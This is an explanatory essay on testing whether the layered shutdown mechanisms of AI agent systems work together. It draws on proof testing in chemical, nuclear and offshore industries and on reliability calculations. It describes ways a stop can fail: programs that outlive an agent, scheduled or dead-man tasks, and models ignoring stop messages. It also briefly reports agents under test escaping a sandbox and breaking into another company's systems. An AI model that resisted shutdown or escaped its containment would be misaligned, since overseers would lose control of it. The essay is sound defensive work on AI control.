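# Testing whether the layered shutdown mechanisms of an AI system work together

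## What layered shutdown consists of, and what it means for the whole to work

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a harness, which is a program that connects the model to files, accounts and software tools. The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions such as changing a record or sending a payment. Agents can also pass work to other agents. An operator who wants to stop the whole system can send a stop message, end the agent's processes, revoke its credentials, cut its network, have the model's provider suspend the model, or remove the computing power. Each of these mechanisms can stop all or part of the system and is called a shutdown layer. A combined shutdown is the behaviour of the whole system when the operator uses two or more layers in the same stop.

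Suppose each of these off switches has passed its own test. Does the system stop when the operator uses them together?

Engineers have long experience of testing shutdown equipment at fixed intervals in nuclear plants, chemical works and offshore platforms, but far less experience of testing it in AI systems. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) bases its definition of a kill switch on emergency-stop buttons and reactor scram rods, and calls the assumption that AI kill switches work "empirically unvalidated". The matter became pressing in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that members of the US Congress have since proposed making a shutdown capability compulsory.

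Companies already sell combined shutdowns, usually operated by a single button. The security company CrowdStrike says the kill switch it sells ends an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The trade publication TechTarget describes a "hard stop" that closes network connections, ends the agent's containers and revokes its keys. Pressing such a button triggers several layers at once, whether or not anyone has tested them together.

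### The six layers

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a model "sends an e-mail", it only outputs a request, and a program with access to the account sends the mail. A stop can therefore act on the model, the program, the program's permissions or the machines they run on, and acting on one can leave the others unchanged.

The mildest layer is the stop message, which asks the agent or its harness to halt and works only as far as the receiving software acts on it. Perez argues that if the message reaches the model as text, the model treats it as one input among others and may not comply. A message to the harness is more reliable, but someone still has to decide what "stop" covers. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an accepted stop means that no new tool starts, no new request goes to the model, open requests for human approval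 lapse, and helper agents stop. Tools already running are handled separately. The harness can kill them and lose the partial work, but background work may continue as long as the harness tells the model about it. A stop message can therefore be carried out as designed while a program is still running.

Process termination does not need the model's cooperation. The operating system ends the program regardless of what the model would have produced next. But the command affects only the processes it names, on the machines where the operator issues it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of an agent that starts a separate program to carry out a task. That program may keep running after the agent is terminated. The agent's credentials also stay valid, so any other software that holds a copy can still use them.

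Revocation withdraws a credential, permission or delegation (authority passed from a person or agent to another agent) but leaves the process running. The process's actions fail only when another system checks for the withdrawn authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal and technical framework for agents, would make withdrawing one credential invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) point out in *VERA* that common revocation mechanisms mostly operate inside one organisation's own domain. A request that another system accepted before the revocation has also already passed the check.

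Network isolation blocks traffic to and from the agent's machines, but software on those machines can still change local files, and other systems continue processing whatever they have already received. For example, Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already ordered. The article reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may also have to interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

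Those links often lead to another company. Many agents use a model that a provider runs on its own servers, and the provider can refuse their requests. Suspending a model can affect more users than intended. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company had no way to sort users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. An agent without its model cannot work out new steps, but a script it has already written can still run, and a harness with a fallback model from a second provider can switch to that model.

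One layer removes the computing power, by switching off servers or halting the jobs on them, but it does not replace the other five. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could block or halt a job that fails authentication, and names engineering and integration as the main barrier to using it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal for chips that would run only under a valid operating licence. However, a powerful system runs across many computers, so that, in Axios' words, "There's no single plug to pull." Cutting the power also leaves what is on the disks intact, including any schedule or saved instruction that takes effect when the power returns, and it does not affect machines that belong to somebody else.

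### When a combined shutdown has succeeded

A dashboard that shows no activity is poor evidence that a system has stopped. Lu's design for a coordinated shutdown would provide better evidence. A controller works from a protected record of everything each agent has started, scheduled or delegated. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, and then a separate verifier looks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions. Lu wrote the design for test environments and reports no experiment with it, so it is a specification and not evidence that the shutdown works. But agents can leave behind the same kinds of processes, tasks and permissions wherever they run, and most of the four checkable conditions below come from this design.

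The first is coverage, which means that every running part of the system, whether agent, helper or launched program, has either ended or lost the ability to act. The definition is this broad because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on that instance or can be interrupted themselves. Coverage requires an inventory, and a verifier that works from the same incomplete inventory as the controller will miss the same parts. What belongs in the inventory depends on why the operator is stopping the system. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that spread because one agent reads another's bad output. For those faults, the inventory has to include agents to which the faulty agent never delegated work.

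The stop must also be complete within a stated time, which depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a corrupted schedule controlled a desk lamp. The first lamp command that a stop could still have prevented came a median of 7.6 seconds after the alarm, and a control command could take about 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest site (the 99th percentile in their main runs). The same comparison applies to hazards more serious than a lamp. The time limit depends on the hazard, and the delay of a combined shutdown has to be measured until the slowest necessary layer has taken effect.

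There must also be no late effect, meaning no action that takes place after the stop because it was queued, scheduled or handed on beforehand. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, states a similar requirement for agent software, that no further effect of the run may occur once the caller observes the stop. Khan dates an effect from its commit point, the moment after which the tool cannot undo the action on its own, such as when it hands an e-mail over for delivery. The condition can then be checked by comparing timestamps, although this needs a convention (one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* counts anything in the same millisecond as "after"). For a combined shutdown, it is stricter and more useful to date a queued job's effect from when the job acts on the world than from when the queue accepted it. A job that acts on the world after the stop is then a late effect, whoever owns the machine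 that runs it.

Finally, shutdown works only if nothing restarts afterwards. Saved instructions and altered configurations can bring the work back, and so can ordinary software that relaunches programs when they stop. Lu describes a harder case, in which a program begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Because stopping the agent would trigger the task, the controller has to disable the task first. The order in which an operator applies the layers can therefore determine whether the shutdown succeeds, even if each layer works.

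Coverage, the absence of late effects and the absence of restarts together amount to quiescence, which means that no further action can occur under the authority the operator withdrew. The time limit sets the deadline for reaching this state. Quiescence is harder to check than whether processes have ended, because it also concerns what can happen later. A verifier who checks the system one minute after the stop will miss a task scheduled for midnight unless they also inspect the schedules.

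The conditions deliberately leave out two things. They do not require the stop to undo earlier harm; as Lu notes, shutdown cannot necessarily reverse a change that an agent has already made in another organisation's system. They also do not count the harm caused by stopping too much, because whether a shutdown worked is a separate question from whether it was wise. Switching off an entire data centre might meet all four conditions and still be a terrible idea, and Perez points out that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release it was supposed to prevent.

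### Hidden faults, and two ways of combining layers

Industrial shutdown equipment is idle nearly all the time. A typical shutdown function has a sensor, a logic unit and a valve, and the valve may stand open for years. If it rusts in place, production continues and no one notices. This is a hidden fault, one that shows only when someone tries to use the function. An unused revocation service can also have a hidden fault, such as an out-of-date address for the server it has to notify.

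A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal such faults, in the simplest case by making the valve move. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function does not work when needed, and it depends largely on the interval between tests. Suppose a valve sticks once in a hundred years on average, and a yearly test finds the fault, which is then promptly repaired. The fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck at a random moment is roughly one in two hundred.

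In a common cause failure, one cause disables more than one layer. For example, two valves may share an air supply. Process termination and credential revocation may both depend on the same administrator login, and if that login fails, the operator loses both.

A component test exercises one layer or function. A combined test exercises several together and checks the end state of the whole system. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure response time and verify that the revocation took effect. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* goes further with a "stand-down drill", which the organisation runs while agents are working as a team to check that they can no longer reach any system or do anything. This is closer to a combined test, but a drill with a team of agents can still use only one layer.

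How useful component tests are depends on how the layers relate to one another, such as whether they are redundant or complementary. Two valves in a row on a single pipe are redundant, because closing either one stops the flow. Two valves on separate pipes that feed the same tank are complementary, because the tank keeps filling unless both are closed. The word "layer" is misleading here because it suggests that each layer backs up another, which is true of only some layers.

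If each layer fails on one demand in a hundred, independently of the others, two redundant layers fail together once in ten thousand demands. But with six complementary layers, at least one fails in about six stops out of a hundred, and one failure is enough to make the stop fail. Common causes matter most for redundant layers, because the one-in-ten-thousand figure depends on independent failures. Both calculations also assume that every path has some layer that closes it.

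The same two layers can be redundant for one path and complementary for another. Ending a process and switching off its server are redundant for stopping that process, because either is enough. But if the agent has also scheduled a task on the server, ending the process doesn't stop that task, and the operator has to switch off the server as well. To judge how reliable a shutdown mechanism is, one therefore has to know which layers would be enough for each path, not just how many layers there are.

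### A running example

The rest of the argument uses a small system based on one from Liu and colleagues, in which two agents, A and B, each delegate to a shared worker, C. The business setting is invented. A retailer uses A to reorder stock and B to handle customer returns. Both need deliveries, so both delegate the booking to C. C may act as long as at least one of A and B still authorises it. It books a delivery by placing a job in the queue of an outside delivery company, whose own software processes the queue overnight.

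All three agents run on servers that the retailer rents, and all three use a model from the same provider. The six layers are all available:

| Layer | Who can use it | What it acts on in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop message | The retailer's operator | The harnesses of A, B and C |
| Process termination | The retailer's operator | The processes of A, B and C |
| Credential revocation | The retailer's identity service | The delegations from A to C and from B to C, and the agents' own keys |
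| Network isolation | The retailer's network staff | Traffic between the rented servers and everything else |
| Suspension of the model | The model's provider | Requests from A, B and C to the model |
| Removal of computing power | The company that rents out the servers | The servers that run A, B and C |

In the late afternoon, the retailer decides to stop the system. A and B are active, and C has just placed a booking, which is in the delivery company's queue. Every layer in the table has passed its most recent component test.

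## How safety-critical industries test shutdown functions, singly and together

The retailer can conclude little from the six passed tests without knowing what they involved. Process plants, nuclear plants and offshore drilling rigs have written rules on how often to test a shutdown function, how to test it and what counts as a pass. Nearly all the tests these rules require are component tests. The few combined tests they require show what engineers thought the component tests would miss.

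### Process plants: from the sensor to the valve

IEC 61511, the international standard for shutdown functions in the process industries, requires periodic proof tests. In *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, the UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains what its inspectors should expect. HSE distinguishes safe failures, which can shut the plant down unnecessarily, from dangerous failures, which can keep the function from working when needed. Automatic diagnostics reveal some dangerous failures, and the proof test has to find the rest.

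Under IEC 61511, the test interval can vary from plant to plant. Engineers estimate how often dangerous faults arise, then choose an interval short enough to keep each function's average probability of failure on demand below its target. HSE's *Discipline guidance* calls for a hazardous site's safety report to give the test frequency and explain how the site derived it. A site that departs from the standard has to justify doing so.

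The most direct method is to test the whole function at once. For example, to test a function that cuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high, a technician raises the pressure at the sensor, or simulates a rise, and checks that the valve closes. According to Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, the written procedure should list every step in order, from preparations to final notifications and records, and an independent expert should review it.

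The alternative is to test the function in parts. Green (2016) points out in *Proof Testing* that this lets a plant test each part at its own interval. It might check the sensor every year but close the valve only when the plant stops for maintenance every four years. Calculations of failure probability allow for this. In a worked example, HSE calculates the probability separately for the sensor, the logic unit and the valve, then adds the results. But the sum includes only the listed parts. If neither test reaches the cable between the sensor and the logic unit, a broken cable can stay hidden indefinitely.

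A function passes if it meets its safety requirements specification, for example by closing a valve within a set time. The calculations typically assume that the test finds every hidden dangerous fault, and Stewart (2017) writes in the trade press that many people take this for granted. HSE has observed that the assumption isn't always true. Testing would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion suppressant. Technicians cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or cannot do so without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Some faults have no direct test. A test can also miss a fault in one of several redundant channels, because the function still works as long as another channel is healthy.

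Valves are the most awkward part to test, because closing one usually stops production. In a partial stroke test, the operator closes the valve only part of the way, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its travel, and then reopens it. This shows whether the valve is stuck without interrupting the process.

A partial stroke test cannot show whether the valve would jam further along, close fully in the required time, or seal. A valve with a damaged seat can pass partial stroke tests for years and still leak in an emergency. Some test equipment also moves the valve without using the part that would release it in a real trip, so the test does not check that part. In HSE's worked example, engineers can treat a valve's failure modes separately and credit the partial stroke test with only the faults it detects. They need a full closure test, done less often, to find the other faults.

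An AI operator can easily mistake the equivalent of a partial stroke test for a full one. Revoking a credential that no agent is using shows that the identity service can process a revocation, but not that an agent in the middle of a job would lose its access.

The edition of IEC 61511 matters when someone checks a plant's tests against it. HSE's proof-testing page cites the 2004 edition, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* cites the 2017 edition as good practice. UK industry also has its own guide, EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (second edition, 2025).

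### Nuclear plants: testing a channel in steps

In a pressurised-water reactor, electric coils hold the control rods above the core. In a reactor trip, enough instrument channels detect a dangerous condition that breakers cut the current to the coils, and the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. US plants test the channels under technical specifications in their licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model specifications, including *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, whose fifth revision appeared in 2021. IEEE 338, an engineering standard that the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.118, also covers this kind of periodic testing.

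Many of the numbers in the model are defaults that each plant replaces with its own. A plant can also manage its test intervals through a separate control programme. The table gives the default intervals for the instruments that start emergency cooling. The model applies the same kinds of test to reactor trip channels.

| Test | Default interval | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel check | 12 hours | An operator compares the channel with others that measure the same quantity | The channel behaves as expected |
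| Logic test | 92 days, staggered | Technicians feed simulated inputs to the logic circuit | The circuit gives the right output |
| Slave relay test | 92 days | Technicians energise the relays that start the safety equipment | Each relay works, and the circuits to the equipment have no breaks |
| Channel operational test | 184 days | Technicians inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable | All devices in the channel work, at the right settings |
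| Channel calibration | 18 months | Technicians adjust the channel's output against known values | The output is accurate over the necessary range |
| Response time test | 18 months, staggered | Technicians time the function, in one go or in steps | The total time is within the limit |

"Staggered" means the plant tests one of its redundant sets of equipment, known as trains, in each interval. A plant with two trains and a 92-day interval therefore tests each train's logic every 184 days.

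The response time of a reactor trip runs from when the measured quantity passes its limit until the coils lose their voltage, which happens before the rods move. A plant can pass a response-time test even if a rod would stick on its way down, so the rods need a separate test.

The relay test is similarly limited, since checking that a circuit has no breaks shows that current could reach a pump's starter but doesn't start the pump. Testing in steps is practical because the plant can keep running while technicians work on one channel and the others protect the reactor. But it also means that no single test necessarily follows a signal from the sensor to the final action.

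### Offshore drilling: whether the valve closes, and whether it holds

A blowout preventer (BOP) is a stack of large valves on top of a well. An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around the drill pipe, while rams close in from the sides. Shear rams cut through the pipe, and a blind shear ram then also seals the hole. The US testing rules are in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*

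These rules have changed several times since the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The government published the most recent amendment in June 2026 as part of a wider update of the industry standards that the regulations incorporate, including API Standard 53 on well control equipment (NIST, 2026). The text of the rules included the amendment by mid-August. A further proposal concerns failure reports and record-keeping and would not change the test intervals (Federal Register, 2026).

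The rules require both function tests, which show that the valve closes, and pressure tests, which show that it holds pressure once closed. Crews must function-test annular preventers and pipe rams every 7 days between pressure tests, and shear rams every 14 days. They must pressure-test the system when they install it and then at least every 14 days, or every 30 days for blind shear rams. They must generally also pressure-test it before drilling out a new string of casing.

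Each pressure test starts low, between 250 and 350 pounds per square inch (psi). If the initial pressure exceeds 500 psi, the crew must release it completely and start again. The crew then tests at high pressure, which for most rams is either the equipment's rated working pressure or 500 psi more than the highest pressure engineers expect at the surface. The equipment passes if it holds the required pressure for five minutes, or three minutes for some surface equipment. If it fails, the crew must fix the problem and retest the affected parts.

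A subsea preventer also has emergency modes, defined in eCFR's *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?* The autoshear closes the well if the upper section of the preventer, which connects it to the rig, detaches. The deadman closes the well if both control units lose hydraulic supply and signals at the same time. Rigs that hold position with thrusters instead of anchors must also have an emergency disconnect sequence, which a person starts by hand to close the well and release the rig.

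Crews test these emergency modes far less often than the ordinary valves. The regulation requires them to function-test the autoshear/deadman and emergency disconnect systems "separately" on deck before lowering the preventer. Within 30 days of the deck test, they must test the deadman again on the seafloor, holding 1,000 psi for five minutes to confirm that the blind shear ram has closed. The testing section sets no calendar interval for repeating the seafloor test, but a crew that suspends work for repairs must repeat it when reconnecting the preventer or its upper section. Without such a suspension, a well can go through many weekly function tests between deadman tests.

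### Overlapping tests and the gaps between them

All three industries test long chains of equipment in parts, which works only if the tests together cover the whole chain. Engineers try to ensure this by overlapping the tests, so that each starts at or before the point where the previous one stopped. If one test covers the circuit from the sensor to a relay, and the next begins one terminal past that relay instead of at it, both can pass even though the wire between them is broken.

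Such gaps turned up repeatedly in US nuclear plants. The NRC issued six notices about incomplete testing between 1988 and 1995. In 1996, it used Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*, to ask every plant to check its procedures. The letter's main example is the Fermi 2 plant, whose owner reviewed the tests in July 1994 for pumps that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown. One procedure covered disconnecting these pumps when power failed, and another covered the instruments, but neither covered the conductors joining the instrument side of the circuit to the electrical side.

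The review then found other kinds of gaps. The procedures did not check that a breaker would stay open when the voltage on its switchboard was too low. It is easy to forget to test that something does not happen when everyone is checking that equipment starts. The plant also had not separately tested the several routes through the emergency cooling logic that could start a diesel generator. If the generator starts, at least one route works, but the others may have failed years ago.

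Offshore rules address this last problem by requiring crews to test each route to the same valve. Crews must alternate their tests between two control stations every week, and the test schedule for a subsea blowout preventer must cover both of its control units.

The retailer's system has gaps much like those at Fermi 2. Suppose one test shows that the identity service records the withdrawal of A's delegation to C, and another shows that C rejects A's jobs once a tester tells C that the delegation is void. Both tests can pass even if the identity service's notice never reaches C.

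When layers are redundant, a combined test can hide the failure of one of them. If the retailer presses a button that triggers all six layers and C's process ends, the operator learns only that at least one layer capable of ending it worked. Process termination might have failed completely, and the process might have ended because its computing power was removed. The operator therefore needs component tests as well as a combined test.

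The NRC considered the gaps in nuclear plants' testing significant because a fault in an untested part could stay hidden for a long time. But it thought that most plants had left out only very small parts of their circuits, and it knew of no case in which a gap had made a safety system unavailable when needed. When the plants tested the circuits properly, most of them worked. The letter is good evidence that competent organisations can overlook gaps in testing for years, but not that many of those gaps hid a fault.

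To fix this, plants had to compare the procedures with the wiring diagrams line by line, including parallel routes, interlocks, bypasses and circuits that block an action. Fermi 2 began making drawings that showed where its tests overlapped. The NRC also reminded plants to run a full functional test after changing a logic circuit, because the routine tests might not cover the change. An AI operator would need a similar drawing of the route from each stop command to its final effect, and would have to revise it whenever the software changed.

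### Testing a power loss and an emergency signal together

Overlapping tests can cover every wire and still miss what happens when two functions operate at once. The clearest industrial example of a test that covers this involves the equipment that keeps a reactor safe after a trip. The fuel continues to give off heat, so electric pumps have to keep cooling it. Designers must allow for an accident in which a pipe breaks and the outside power supply also fails, leaving diesel generators to supply the power. NRC's *AC Sources* explains that these generators belong to redundant trains, so losing one train does not prevent the minimum safety functions.

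In the NRC's model for Westinghouse plants, the combined test is normally due every 18 months and runs as follows:

1. With the reactor in cold shutdown or refuelling, operators apply a loss-of-power signal together with an emergency actuation signal. Either signal can be real or simulated.
2. The emergency buses, the switchboards that feed the safety equipment, lose their power.
3. Breakers disconnect equipment from the buses, so that the generator does not have to start all of it at once.
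4. The diesel generator starts automatically and, within 10 seconds, supplies the equipment that stays permanently connected.
5. A load sequencer connects the emergency loads, such as cooling pumps, in a set order.
6. Operators check that the voltage settles between 3,740 and 4,580 volts and the frequency between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and that the generator supplies the equipment for at least five minutes.

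The model also requires each signal to be tested alone, and comparing the three tests shows why the combined one is necessary:

| | Power loss alone | Emergency signal alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency buses | Lose outside power | Keep outside power | Lose outside power |
| Diesel generator | Starts and supplies the buses | Starts, but the buses stay on outside power | Starts and supplies the buses |
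| Equipment that starts | Equipment for an ordinary shutdown | Emergency equipment | Emergency equipment |
| Source of its power | Diesel generator | Outside supply | Diesel generator |

Only the combined test makes the diesel generator start the emergency equipment. Suppose a generator can power the equipment for an ordinary shutdown, but its voltage collapses when a large emergency pump starts. It would pass the power-loss test, which never starts that pump, and the emergency-signal test, which runs the pump on outside power. The model also includes a 24-hour run under heavy load, but a steady load doesn't reproduce the effect of pumps starting one after another.

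Some settings also change only when the power loss and the emergency signal coincide. A diesel engine has automatic trips that stop it to prevent damage, but in a real emergency, losing the cooling would be worse than damaging the engine. A separate check in the model therefore verifies that the generator bypasses its less critical trips when both conditions are present.

One plant's specification in the NRC's records adds another check to the combined test. The bus normally has protection that disconnects equipment when the voltage is low. This protection must be inactive while the generator is the only source of power, because the voltage dips as each large motor starts and the protection could disconnect the equipment again. It must become active again once the generator's breaker opens. The test checks both changes, and it requires the generator to start within 10 seconds and take on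 its load in less than 30.

Passing the combined test is evidence that the equipment can handle two signals that arrive together. In a real accident, the power might fail later. According to the NRC, this can happen because a reactor trip stops the plant from supplying electricity to the grid, the local voltage sags, and protective relays then cut off the outside supply. The emergency pumps may already be running by then, so the breakers have to disconnect them and the sequencer has to start again. *Technical Findings Related to GSI-171* (Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, 1997) examines this sequence for the NRC as a separate safety issue. The same two events can make different demands on the equipment when they occur in a different order, much as the order of Lu's shutdown steps can determine whether a hidden task starts.

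The model also requires plants to start their diesel generators simultaneously, by default once every ten years. Plants have already successfully started each generator individually many times. Starting them together can show whether they interfere with each other or depend on something that cannot serve them all at once.

In offshore drilling, the seafloor test of the deadman system comes closest to a combined test because it covers multiple failures and a sequence of actions, although in only one emergency mode. The system activates only when both control units have lost both hydraulic supply and signals, so testing one failure at a time would never trigger it. It must then close at least two shear rams in sequence, with enough delay between them for the best seal.

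Testing the other modes separately does not show whether one would still work after another had used equipment they share. The autoshear and the deadman may draw on the same bottles of pressurised fluid, and an underwater robot may also use those bottles when it operates the preventer as a backup. Each function can pass a test that begins with full bottles, even if the deadman would leave too little fluid for the robot to close another ram. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the crew to record the pressure remaining after the deadman test. The crew can then compare it with what the next function would need, without running every combination.

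### Why full combined tests are rare

None of these tests uses every shutdown function at once. One reason is lost production, because fully closing a process valve interrupts the flow, and the nuclear test requires the reactor to be in cold shutdown or refuelling. To avoid unnecessary tests, the NRC lets a plant count an unplanned event that met the test's requirements. A real power failure can therefore serve as a test if enough data was recorded to check the criteria.

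Preparing for tests takes a lot of work too. The NRC estimated that each response to Generic Letter 96-01 would take an average of 2,000 hours, presumably spent mostly on comparing drawings with procedures. Plant staff also have to accept the interruption tests cause. Control Global remarks that specifying partial stroke tests is pointless if the operations team will not carry them out.

Wear is a more disputed reason. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which represents the oil and gas industry, claims that pressure-testing blowout preventers too often fatigues their rubber parts and makes them less reliable. The industry also saves money when it tests less. The Federal Register (1997) reports a study that found no statistical difference in failure rates between preventers tested at least every 7 days and those tested every 8 to 14 days. This suggests that testing more often brought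 little benefit, but not that it caused damage. Operators may now test every 21 days if they have an approved plan for monitoring the preventer's condition. Software does not fatigue like rubber, so this objection barely applies to AI systems.

The test itself can also be dangerous. HSE's *Discipline guidance* asks sites to show that they have considered whether operating a safety system could start an accident. For example, a valve that shuts suddenly can send a pressure surge through the pipes behind it. Before a deadman test on the seafloor, the crew has to secure the well, put barriers in place if the well has contained hydrocarbons, and keep a robot there. The rig must also be able to disconnect quickly in case it drifts off position. Simulating a power loss at a running reactor would create some of the conditions that the emergency equipment exists to handle, so the NRC normally restricts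 the combined test to times when the reactor is shut down. Testing more functions together makes it harder to keep a working one in reserve in case the test goes wrong.

A test can also leave a function disabled, because technicians often have to switch off part of a safety system to test it. By default, the NRC's model allows a plant to bypass one train of the emergency actuation logic for up to four hours if the other train works. Time limits like this keep the gap in protection short, but if someone forgets to remove the bypass, the test has introduced a hidden fault.

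The model includes a check for one version of this problem. Operators run a diesel generator in test mode, connected to its bus, and then apply an emergency signal, which must override the test mode and return the generator to readiness. AI systems need the same precaution. The retailer might exempt C's delivery-company account from revocation during a drill so that real deliveries can continue. If nobody removes the exemption afterwards, the drill is recorded as a pass, but the next real revocation leaves C's account open.

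## What tests of single parts imply about the combination

Industrial plants can manage with few combined tests partly because their engineers calculate what the component tests imply for the whole. The failure probability of a single function is fairly easy to calculate. To combine the probabilities for several functions, an engineer also needs to know how often the functions fail together, which component tests do not measure.

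### One function, tested at intervals

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard formula in a set of lecture slides (PFD is the probability of failure on demand, and an RBD is a reliability block diagram). Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise, and τ the time between proof tests. Just after a test, the function works. After a time t, the chance that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, and the next test resets it. Its average is half its peak:

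average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years on average, and the plant tests the function yearly. The average probability of failure on demand is then 0.01, which means the function is out of action, undetected, for an average of about three and a half days a year.

The formula assumes that λ stays constant, that the test finds every fault, and that repairs are quick and leave the function as good as new. Since real tests miss some faults, *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, also by Lundteigen and Rausand, adds a separate term for failures that the test cannot reveal. More frequent testing reduces λτ/2 but not that term. If the retailer's identity service can revoke idle credentials but not busy ones, and the test always uses an idle one, daily tests will miss the fault just as yearly tests would.

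Estimating λ is also hard. With the values above, a function passes about 49 yearly tests on average before it fails one, so ten years of passes are weak evidence about whether λ is 0.02 or 0.002. The Norwegian offshore industry pools its records to get around this. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws on 54 facilities and more than 3 billion hours of operation for equipment above the sea surface alone. An AI operator would need similar pooled records for revocation services before it could trust the formula's result.

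### A second channel, and causes that both channels share

If two redundant valves have the same λ and τ and their faults are independent, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The average over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.00013.

Squaring the single-valve figure would give 0.0001, which is too low. The valves develop faults independently, but the plant tests both on the same day, so the risk of a fault peaks in both at the same time, just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would reduce the probability that both are faulty to about 0.00008, which is one advantage of the staggered tests in nuclear plants.

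Faults often do have something to do with each other. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps the most widely used way to allow for this. It splits λ into a part (1 − β)λ that strikes each channel separately and a part βλ that disables all the channels at once. The shared part behaves like a single function with its own hidden faults, so for two channels:

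average probability of failure on demand ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If β is 10%, separate faults contribute about 0.0001 and shared causes contribute 0.001. The same reasoning extends to a third channel:

| Arrangement (λ = 0.02 a year, τ = 1 year) | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 |
| Two independent channels | 0.00013 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.0011 |
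| Three channels, β = 10% | 0.0010 |

If faults were independent, adding a second valve would make the function 75 times as reliable. If 10% of each valve's faults come from shared causes, it makes the function only nine times as reliable, and shared causes account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk. A third valve then adds almost nothing, because in the model a shared cause disables every valve. This assumption can be too pessimistic, since some shared causes disable only two of the three valves.

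Engineers often set β by judgement. IEC 61508, the general standard on safety equipment, has a 37-question checklist that gives values from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary and note that the standard does not explain them.

Field data suggest that the usual values of β were too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They proposed values between 11% and 20% for equipment groups that the industry's handbook had put at 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, β rose from 5% to 12%, which would raise the pair's failure probability in the example above from about 0.0006 to 0.0013. The results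 varied a lot between installations, and some had no common cause failures in certain groups. Ottermo and colleagues used the study to update the handbook.

All these values are for channels of the same type, such as two shutdown valves. An AI system's shutdown layers are less alike. The software that revokes a credential, for example, has little in common with the switch that cuts power to a server. This difference rules out some shared causes of failure, such as a manufacturing defect, but many remain. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. Their coupling factors include shared staff, procedures and location. Two of the retailer's layers could share no software and still depend on the same engineer following the same out-of-date instructions.

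Data from nuclear plants support this concern. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 common cause events at nuclear plants, 173 of which disabled every redundant component in the group. The main causes of these complete failures were human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects. The database now includes nine events in which components of different types failed together because of subtle dependencies, often in the electrical supply. Digital control equipment accounts for only ten events, five of them complete failures. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, and the project plans to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

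When engineers know of a specific shared cause, they can include it in the calculation directly and use β only for causes they have not identified. Suppose process termination and revocation each fail on 1% of demands, and half of those failures come from the administrator login they share. The chance that both fail is then at least 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% that multiplying the two failure rates would give.

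### When the dependence is unknown

Often nobody can estimate β or list the shared causes, but component results still limit how the combination can behave. For example, if three layers each fail on 1% of demands, then each fails in ten of 1,000 attempted stops. The failures can range from all three layers failing in the same ten stops to single layers failing in thirty different stops.

| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
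|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant layers (the stop fails if all three fail) | 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Complementary layers (the stop fails if any fails) | 3% | 2.97% | 1% |

In general, a redundant set of layers fails at most as often as its most reliable layer. A complementary set fails at least as often as its least reliable layer, and its failure probability is at most the sum of the layers' individual failure probabilities. Dependence therefore has opposite effects on the two arrangements, because redundancy gives no protection when all the layers fail together, whereas complementary layers that fail together cause fewer shutdown attempts to fail than if they failed separately.

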